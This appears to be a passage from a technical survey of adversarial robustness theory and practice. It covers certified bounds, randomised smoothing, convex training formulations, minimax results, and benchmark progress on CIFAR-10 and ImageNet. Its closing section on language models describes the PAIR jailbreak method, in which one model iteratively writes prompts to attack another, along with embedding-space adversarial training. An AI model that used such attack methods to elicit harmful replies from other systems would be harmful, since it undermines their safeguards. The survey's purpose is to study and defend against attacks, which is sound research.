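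The theorem does not cover PGD, because PGD's projection step is not smooth. The MNIST experiment therefore used ten steps of gradient ascent without projection, so the attack had no fixed budget. Differentiating through this attack gave better robustness than holding it fixed, which is consistent with the theory. But the guarantee covers only the algorithms that the learner trained against, so a different attack may still succeed.

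### Training on an upper bound

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the robust loss instead of the lower bound that an attack provides. If the upper bound is low, no allowed perturbation can cause a high loss.

*Interval bounds* are the simplest kind. To find them, one starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes a range for every hidden unit, layer by layer. Take the earlier network with hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and let the score be their sum minus 0.5. At x = 0.1 with a budget of 0.3, the input lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The first unit then lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the score is at most 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1.

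The true maximum is |0.4| − 0.5 = −0.1, so the network classifies every allowed input as −1. The interval bound is too high to rule out +1 because it allows both units to reach their maxima at once, which is impossible for any single input.

*Linear relaxation* accounts for the shared input. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over that interval. In the example, the lines for the two ReLUs are (2/3)(x + 0.2) and (1/3)(0.4 − x). Their sum is x/3 + 0.267, which is at most 0.4 when x is at most 0.4. The bound on the score is now −0.1, which is exact and certifies the answer.

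In deeper networks the relaxation is usually inexact, and its errors accumulate from layer to layer. Some looseness is unavoidable, because approximating the true maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard. *Semidefinite relaxation* replaces the ReLU's equations with a larger convex set that can also capture relations between units, but it takes more computation.

To train with any of these bounds, the learner computes the highest loss that the bounds permit and takes a gradient step to lower it. This calculation replaces the attacker's search, so the learner cannot underestimate the worst-case loss by stopping at a local maximum. The loss bound is still non-convex in the weights, as *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) points out for the linear and semidefinite methods.

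Training on a bound also favours networks for which the bound is tight, which explains why the bound-trained MNIST networks in the earlier mixed-integer experiments were so easy to verify. Training this way reduced robustness only slightly at the smallest budget, 0.1.

### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. This avoids computing bounds through the network. If the most frequent answer has probability p greater than ½ under this noise, no perturbation with Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

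The proof needs no knowledge of the network:

1. A perturbation δ shifts the centre of the noise. The probability of the top answer changes because the shifted noise lands in different places.
2. Among all regions that the original noise hits with probability p, the one that loses the most probability under this shift is a half-space whose flat edge is perpendicular to δ.
3. For that half-space, the probability falls from Φ(z) to Φ(z − ‖δ‖/σ), where z = Φ⁻¹(p).
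4. This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is below σz. For any other region, the probability falls by no more.

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, z is about 2 and the certified radius is about 1. The guarantee holds for networks with any depth and any type of hidden unit, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. More noise extends the radius for a given p, but it makes the images harder to classify, so engineers usually train the network on noisy images.

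*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) notes that smoothing suits ℓ2 attacks better than the more common ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius requires p to be at least 0.99975. The user must estimate p by sampling, and even if every sample gives the same answer, establishing such a high p with 99.9% confidence takes about 27,000 runs of the network for one image.

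### Two-layer training as a convex program

The changes so far leave the learner's problem non-convex. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 how to rewrite ordinary training as a convex program, and Bai and colleagues extended the idea to robust training. The rewriting works as follows:

1. For each hidden unit, record which training inputs switch it on. With this pattern fixed, the unit's outputs on the training data are linear in its weights.
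2. Merge the unit's incoming weights and the size of its output weight into one vector by multiplying them.
3. Give every possible pattern two such vectors, one for units with positive output weights and one for units with negative ones. Linear inequalities force each vector to produce its own pattern.
4. Minimise the loss plus a penalty on the lengths of the vectors.

The network's output on the training data is now linear in the variables, so any convex loss gives a convex problem. If the network is wide enough, this problem has the same minimum value as ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights, and some optimal network has at most n + 1 hidden units for n training inputs.

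In the earlier example of non-convexity, the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) computed the same function, but their midpoint computed zero. The convex program assigns vectors to patterns rather than to numbered units, so both settings become the same point, and averaging them no longer changes the function.

For the robust version, Bai and colleagues require each unit to keep its pattern under every allowed perturbation. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means

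|v·x| ≥ ε‖v‖₁ for every training input x and every vector v,

with the sign of v·x that the pattern prescribes. The output is then linear in the perturbation, so the hinge and two-class cross-entropy losses have the same kind of closed-form worst case as a linear classifier. The program gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable robust loss because it excludes networks whose units switch under attack. This is a severe restriction, since each unit's switching boundary must stay at least ε away from every training input.

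The exact program is also far too large for standard datasets. For n inputs whose data matrix has rank r, the number of patterns without an attack can reach

2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r.

This is about 11,000 for 40 points in the plane. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and a rank of up to 3,072, it is about 10^5,060. The robust program needs at least as many patterns, because perturbations can create new ones.

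Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. They prove that if the number of sampled patterns is proportional to n, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the loss. For CIFAR-10, it would take about a million patterns to be 90% sure that another one has at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss. The theorem does not bound the distance to the exact minimum.

The test of the robust program used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, shrunk to 147 colour values each, with 36 sampled patterns and an attack budget of 10 on the 255-step scale. The program gave higher accuracy than adversarial training with FGSM or PGD, with and without an attack. The linear and semidefinite relaxations did worse. Under a PGD attack, their accuracies were 58.7% and 40.5%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training, so training on a loose bound can be worse than no robust training. The test is too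 small to show that convex training would beat PGD on a full benchmark.

Another of their experiments shows that reaching the global minimum need not improve accuracy on new data. They trained networks without attacks to tell the handwritten digits 2 and 8 apart. A high-precision convex solver reached a training loss of 1.1 but an accuracy of only 71.0% on test images. SGD stopped at a loss of 422 and was 98.9% accurate. A less precise convex method, with a loss of 223, matched SGD's accuracy but took about eleven times as long.

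### Optimising over all classifiers

The non-convexity in the weights disappears if the learner may choose any classifier instead of a network. With two classes, let u(x) be the probability of answering +1 at x. The attacker maximises u within the budget if the true label is −1, and maximises 1 − u if the true label is +1. If we average two classifiers, the attacker's maximum is no higher than the average of the two original maxima, so the robust error is convex in u. This argument fails for network weights because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs.

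A randomised classifier has no lower robust error than the best deterministic one. Suppose a randomised classifier answers +1 at a point x with probability u(x). Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers +1 wherever u is above t. The robust error of u is the average of these classifiers' robust errors over all t, so at least one of them does at least as well as u.

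The attacker's problem also becomes simple if we define an attack as a rule, possibly randomised, for moving the whole data distribution. For a fixed classifier, the error is linear in the distribution of moved data. Both sides' problems then have the form that minimax theorems require, so the order of play no longer matters.

Suppose three quarters of the examples are at 0 with label +1 and one quarter are at 1 with label −1. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can move them all to 0.5. Any classifier must then treat them all the same way, so its error is at least 25%, even if it is chosen after the attack is known. Always answering +1 gives an error of 25% against every attack, so the min-max and max-min values are both 25%. With a budget below 0.5, the attacker cannot move both groups to the same point, and both values are zero.

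Frank and Niles-Weed proved a general theorem of this kind for surrogate losses in two-class problems. The lowest robust loss over all measurable classifiers equals the highest loss that an attacker can force by moving the data before the learner chooses a classifier. Both an optimal classifier and an optimal attack exist. This optimal attack appeared earlier in the conditions under which convex losses are consistent.

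Existence needs a proof because the standard arguments ignore sets of probability zero and so do not apply directly. In ordinary classification, changing the answer at one point of a continuous distribution does not affect the error. Under attack, the change can affect a whole neighbourhood, because an attacker can move any input within ε of that point to it.

Another approach splits the robust error into two parts, the ordinary error and the probability that an input is classified correctly but a perturbation within the budget would make the classification wrong. When the budget is small, the second part is roughly proportional to the length of the decision boundary. If points are spread evenly over a unit square and the classifier separates them correctly along a straight line of length 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 makes the points in a strip of width 0.1 vulnerable, which is 10% of them. A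 winding boundary of length 3 would expose up to about 30%. Robust training over all classifiers is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on boundary length.

The adversarial total variation is a convex extension of this penalty to classifiers with values between 0 and 1. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* derives a dual formula for it and uses that formula to describe its subgradients, which appear in the conditions that an optimal classifier must satisfy.

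These theorems identify the best possible classifier but give no practical way to compute it, because the learner would have to know the data distribution and choose a value at every possible input. Once the learner must use a network of fixed size, the set of available functions is generally no longer convex, and the order of play can matter again, as in the game that Gao, Liu and Yu studied. Li and Telgarsky connect the two settings by showing that wide networks can approach the best robust loss over all measurable classifiers, but only if training uses an exact attack.

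## How far theory trails experiment, and how much of the gap the structure explains

While theorists studied simplified versions of robust training, engineers kept training deep networks on the original problem, and their networks became much more robust. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks this progress using AutoAttack, or a stronger attack if one is known.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

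The table lists milestones on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Accuracies are percentages of the test photographs. A WRN-70-16 is a wide residual network with 70 layers, 16 times as wide as the basic design.

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WRN-34-10, PGD training | None | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | WRN-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.9 | 53.1 |
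| 2019 | WRN-28-10, TRADES | 500,000 photographs | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated images | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | Generated images | 95.8 | 75.0 |

The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. RobustBench did not list it in April 2026. Training ran for 10,000 passes of 50,000 images each, which at the reported speed takes about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. MeanSparse, a method that modifies the finished 2024 network, scored even higher under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy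 to 73.1%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

Robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 of the leaderboard's networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design. The robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the 2024 network, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The next table compares that network with the conditions under which theorists have proved that adversarial training works.

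| | The 2024 network | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 94 layers | Mostly one hidden layer; deep networks only near their starting weights |
| Width | At most 1,024 channels per layer | In the deep case, about 650 billion units per layer if the unspecified constants are 1 |
| Attack in training | Ten PGD steps | Usually an exact attack, or a guarantee that holds only for the training attack |
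| Data | Ten classes of real and generated images | Mostly two classes, simple clusters or well-separated points |
| Loss | TRADES with softened labels | The robust loss itself |

The network's hidden units are SiLUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, so its loss under any fixed perturbation has no kinks. In this respect it fits the theory better than a ReLU network would, because the convergence proof for weakly convex losses requires this smoothness. But the proof also requires an exact attack, which PGD does not provide. Latorre and colleagues, who corrected the theory of descent directions, acknowledge that current theory does not explain PGD's success with standard networks.

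### Early stopping and generated images

Much of the progress came from practices that no theorem had recommended, such as early stopping. Rice and colleagues showed that PGD training, stopped at its best point, has a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% that had made TRADES seem a clear advance on it. The TRADES figure also depended on choosing a network from partway through training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it overfitted, as PGD training does, and its error rose to 50.6%.

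Choosing when to stop therefore reduced the error by several points, while changing the loss made almost no difference. The best stopping point for each method was chosen using test images, which makes both errors look slightly too low but does not favour either method. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate more smoothly, but the networks still overfitted and their best robust error was worse.

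The other practice is training on images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one and changed almost nothing else in the training method. Robust accuracy for the WRN-70-16 rose from 66.1% to 70.7%. For the smaller WRN-28-10, one million images from the new model gave 63.35%, about the same as 100 million from the old one.

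Wu, Song and colleagues isolated the effect of generated images by changing only their share of the training data. They trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 passes each time and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack.

| Share of generated images | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 73.6 |

Robust accuracy rose by 17 points with no change to the attack, the loss or the optimiser. The gain may be smaller for convolutional networks, because vision transformers overfit small datasets easily.

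Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The formula is a description of measurements, with no derivation from the robust training problem, but it made a useful prediction. It implied that the 2023 record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation spent on it. A network with 79 million weights then reached 71.6% for the same computation.

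The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 2024 network used. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

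Part of this ceiling comes from the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the AI model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some of the remaining robust error comes from the attacked images rather than from the training.

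Scaling has also worked on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a network with a billion weights, trained on a billion images. Wu, Huang and colleagues reached 71.5% in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025).

### A case where theory led

The idea of adding unlabelled photographs, which produced the 59.5% result in 2019, began with a theorem about sample size. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, centred at θ* and −θ*. The coordinates of θ* have typical size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). A simple linear classifier uses the average of yᵢxᵢ over n training examples as its weight vector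 w. The number of examples it needs follows from the closed-form attack on a linear classifier:

1. On a new example, the margin y w·x averages about d. If the noise is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), one training example is enough for 99% accuracy without an attack.
2. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε takes ε‖w‖₁ off the margin. Each coordinate of w contains noise of size about d^(1/4)/√n, and there are d coordinates, so the noise alone lets the attacker remove about εd^(5/4)/√n.
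3. This is less than d only if n is larger than about ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has a robust error close to 50%, regardless of the model or optimiser.

The growth rate matters more here than the numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so with ε = ¼, ε²√d is only about 3.5. The theorem would not predict a large gap at that size unless its unspecified constants are large.

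Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that robustness requires stable answers around each input, and that stability should not need labels. They proved this in the same Gaussian model. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples guesses labels for many unlabelled ones, and a second classifier averages the results. The guesses need only be right clearly more often than wrong, because the average then still points towards θ* while the noise shrinks. Up to a constant factor, the method needs no more labels than ordinary learning, and the unlabelled examples supply the extra data that robustness requires.

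They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They used an ordinary network to label 500,000 extra photographs, then trained a second network on them with TRADES. Under the strongest attack they tried, the second network was 62.5% accurate, compared with 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network. Ordinary training on the same extra data gave 0%, so the data helped only with robust training. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels with true ones added at most one percentage point, as the theory suggests. The theorem helped them decide what data to collect, but it did not explain why adversarial training of a deep network succeeds.

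### Do the four properties cause the lag?

One reason to blame the structure is that each property breaks a specific step in a standard proof. For example, kinks violate the smoothness assumption of the descent lemma, and non-concavity means an attack may not find the exact maximum that Danskin's theorem requires. Theory also does much better when these difficulties are absent. For some linear models, theorists can predict the robust loss throughout training.

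Ordinary training of deep networks, which involves no attacker, also lacks a complete theory. The loss is still non-convex in the weights, and proofs still rely on special conditions such as extreme width. Rice and colleagues point out that classical statistical theory does not explain why ordinary deep networks generalise so well. The properties the attacker adds can therefore explain only why the theory of robust training is further behind, for example why so many of its proofs assume an exact attack.

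Robust accuracy is also much lower than ordinary accuracy, and difficult optimisation and limited data are both possible causes. If optimisation were the main obstacle, robust error would be high even on the training images. If the network were overfitting limited data, robust error would be low on those images but high on new ones, and more data would help even with the same optimiser.

Schmidt and colleagues observed the second pattern on CIFAR-10. Their wide residual network correctly classified all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. PGD may have missed some errors on the training images, but accuracy was still about 50 points lower on test images under the same kind of attack.

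Changes to the optimisation have also brought smaller gains than changes to the data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gradually raising the budget lowered robust error by at most 1.6 points. With the standard robust loss, the stable algorithm ME-A gave a gain of less than one point, while extra data gave 7.6. Optimisation still matters, since a network trained against FGSM can have no robustness to PGD. But once PGD training works, data appear to limit robustness more than optimisation does.

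Adversarial training can reduce robustness when data are scarce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier with fewer examples than dimensions. In their model, one coordinate equals r/2 or −r/2 depending on the class, and the others contain noise. The attacker can change only the informative coordinate.

With so few examples, accidental patterns in the noise also separate the training data. If those patterns alone give a margin of g, the classifier with the largest margin under attack weights the signal and the noise in the ratio (r/2 − ε) to g. Take r = 12, g = 6, noise with standard deviation 1, and a test budget of 4.5:

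- After ordinary training, the ratio is 6 to 6. The attack reduces the signal from 6 to 1.5, and the robust error is about 7%.
- After adversarial training with a budget of 4.5, the ratio is 1.5 to 6. The classifier relies mostly on noise, and the robust error is about 35%.

The problem is convex and the classifier is its exact solution, so the optimisation does not cause the effect. Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect with deep networks on photographs of birds, using an attack that changed the lighting on the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with few training examples and lowered it with many. These attacks visibly remove information about the object, so the result does not apply directly to small ℓ∞ perturbations.

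*Does Order Matter* proves that if a model overfits unaltered data and its output changes slowly enough with the input, there must also be a gap between its robust losses on training and unseen data. This result holds regardless of how the learner found the weights.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proved, however, that in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) had described the known bounds on sample size as exponential in the VC dimension.

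This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the number of examples needed in the worst case is of order d with or without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian data are an unusually easy case, where one example is enough for ordinary learning and about √d are enough for robust learning. The 2026 theorem also compares ordinary and robust learning for a fixed class of classifiers, whereas Gao, Cai and colleagues showed that fitting data robustly may require a class with a much larger VC dimension.

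Generated images further complicate the data explanation. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 generator without external data, so its images contain no information about the world beyond the original training set. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every procedure that starts from the training set, including one that trains a generator first. CIFAR-10 must therefore have contained enough information for about 71% robust accuracy, and earlier methods failed to use it.

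That suggests the training method overfits, not that there is too little data in absolute terms. The kinks could contribute by making training unstable, as the stability bounds suggest. But Wang, Pang and colleagues found that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting even though training still used the maximum over perturbations, so kinks alone are not enough to cause it.

### Language models

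Robust training takes a different form for language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker must replace tokens or add new ones, because a token, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by 3%. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

The inner problem becomes a search through this finite list. A worst prompt always exists, but the loss has no gradient with respect to a discrete choice, so an attack has to try edits or use gradients only as a guide. The maximum still creates kinks where two prompts tie, and the loss is still non-convex in the weights. The training loss can also be further from the real aim than it is for images, because the aim is often to prevent harmful replies, and a person or an automatic judge has to decide which replies are harmful. Automatic judges make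 mistakes, so Robey compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts.

Some attacks search directly over text. In Robey's PAIR method, one language model writes prompts to attack another and revises them after each reply. Finding a successful prompt takes 34 seconds on average and costs about three cents. This is cheap for testing but slow for training, since attacking 100,000 prompts one after another would take about 39 days.

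Continuous adversarial training avoids the search by adding a small perturbation to the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. This makes the inner problem continuous, so PGD works as it does for images, with the same risk of stopping at a local maximum.

Perturbed embeddings usually correspond to no real text. If the budget is large enough to include every token swap the attacker could make, the worst loss over embeddings is an upper bound on the worst loss over those swaps. A small budget gives no such guarantee. For example, if the nearest other token is 0.5 away, a budget of 0.1 includes no swaps. Perturbing existing embeddings also does not directly represent attacks that lengthen the prompt.

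*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a bound that helps explain why such training might still protect against attacks on the prompt. It studies a simplified model with an embedding layer and linear self-attention, which learns a task from examples in its prompt. For a given attack, the robust loss on unseen data is at most of order

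Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. Here σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, σ_min is the smallest of them, and ε is the training budget in the embedding space. A further factor grows with the strength of the attack.

With four singular values equal to 1, the fraction falls from 4 at ε = 0 to 0.24 at ε = 2. If one of them is 3 instead, the fraction at ε = 2 is 4.9, so the bound is lower when the embedding stretches all directions about equally. The added constant does not shrink as ε grows, so the theorem cannot guarantee a robust loss near zero. The theorem also requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input examples.

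Scale has improved robustness less reliably in language models than in image classifiers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that scaling studies found larger language models were not consistently more robust.
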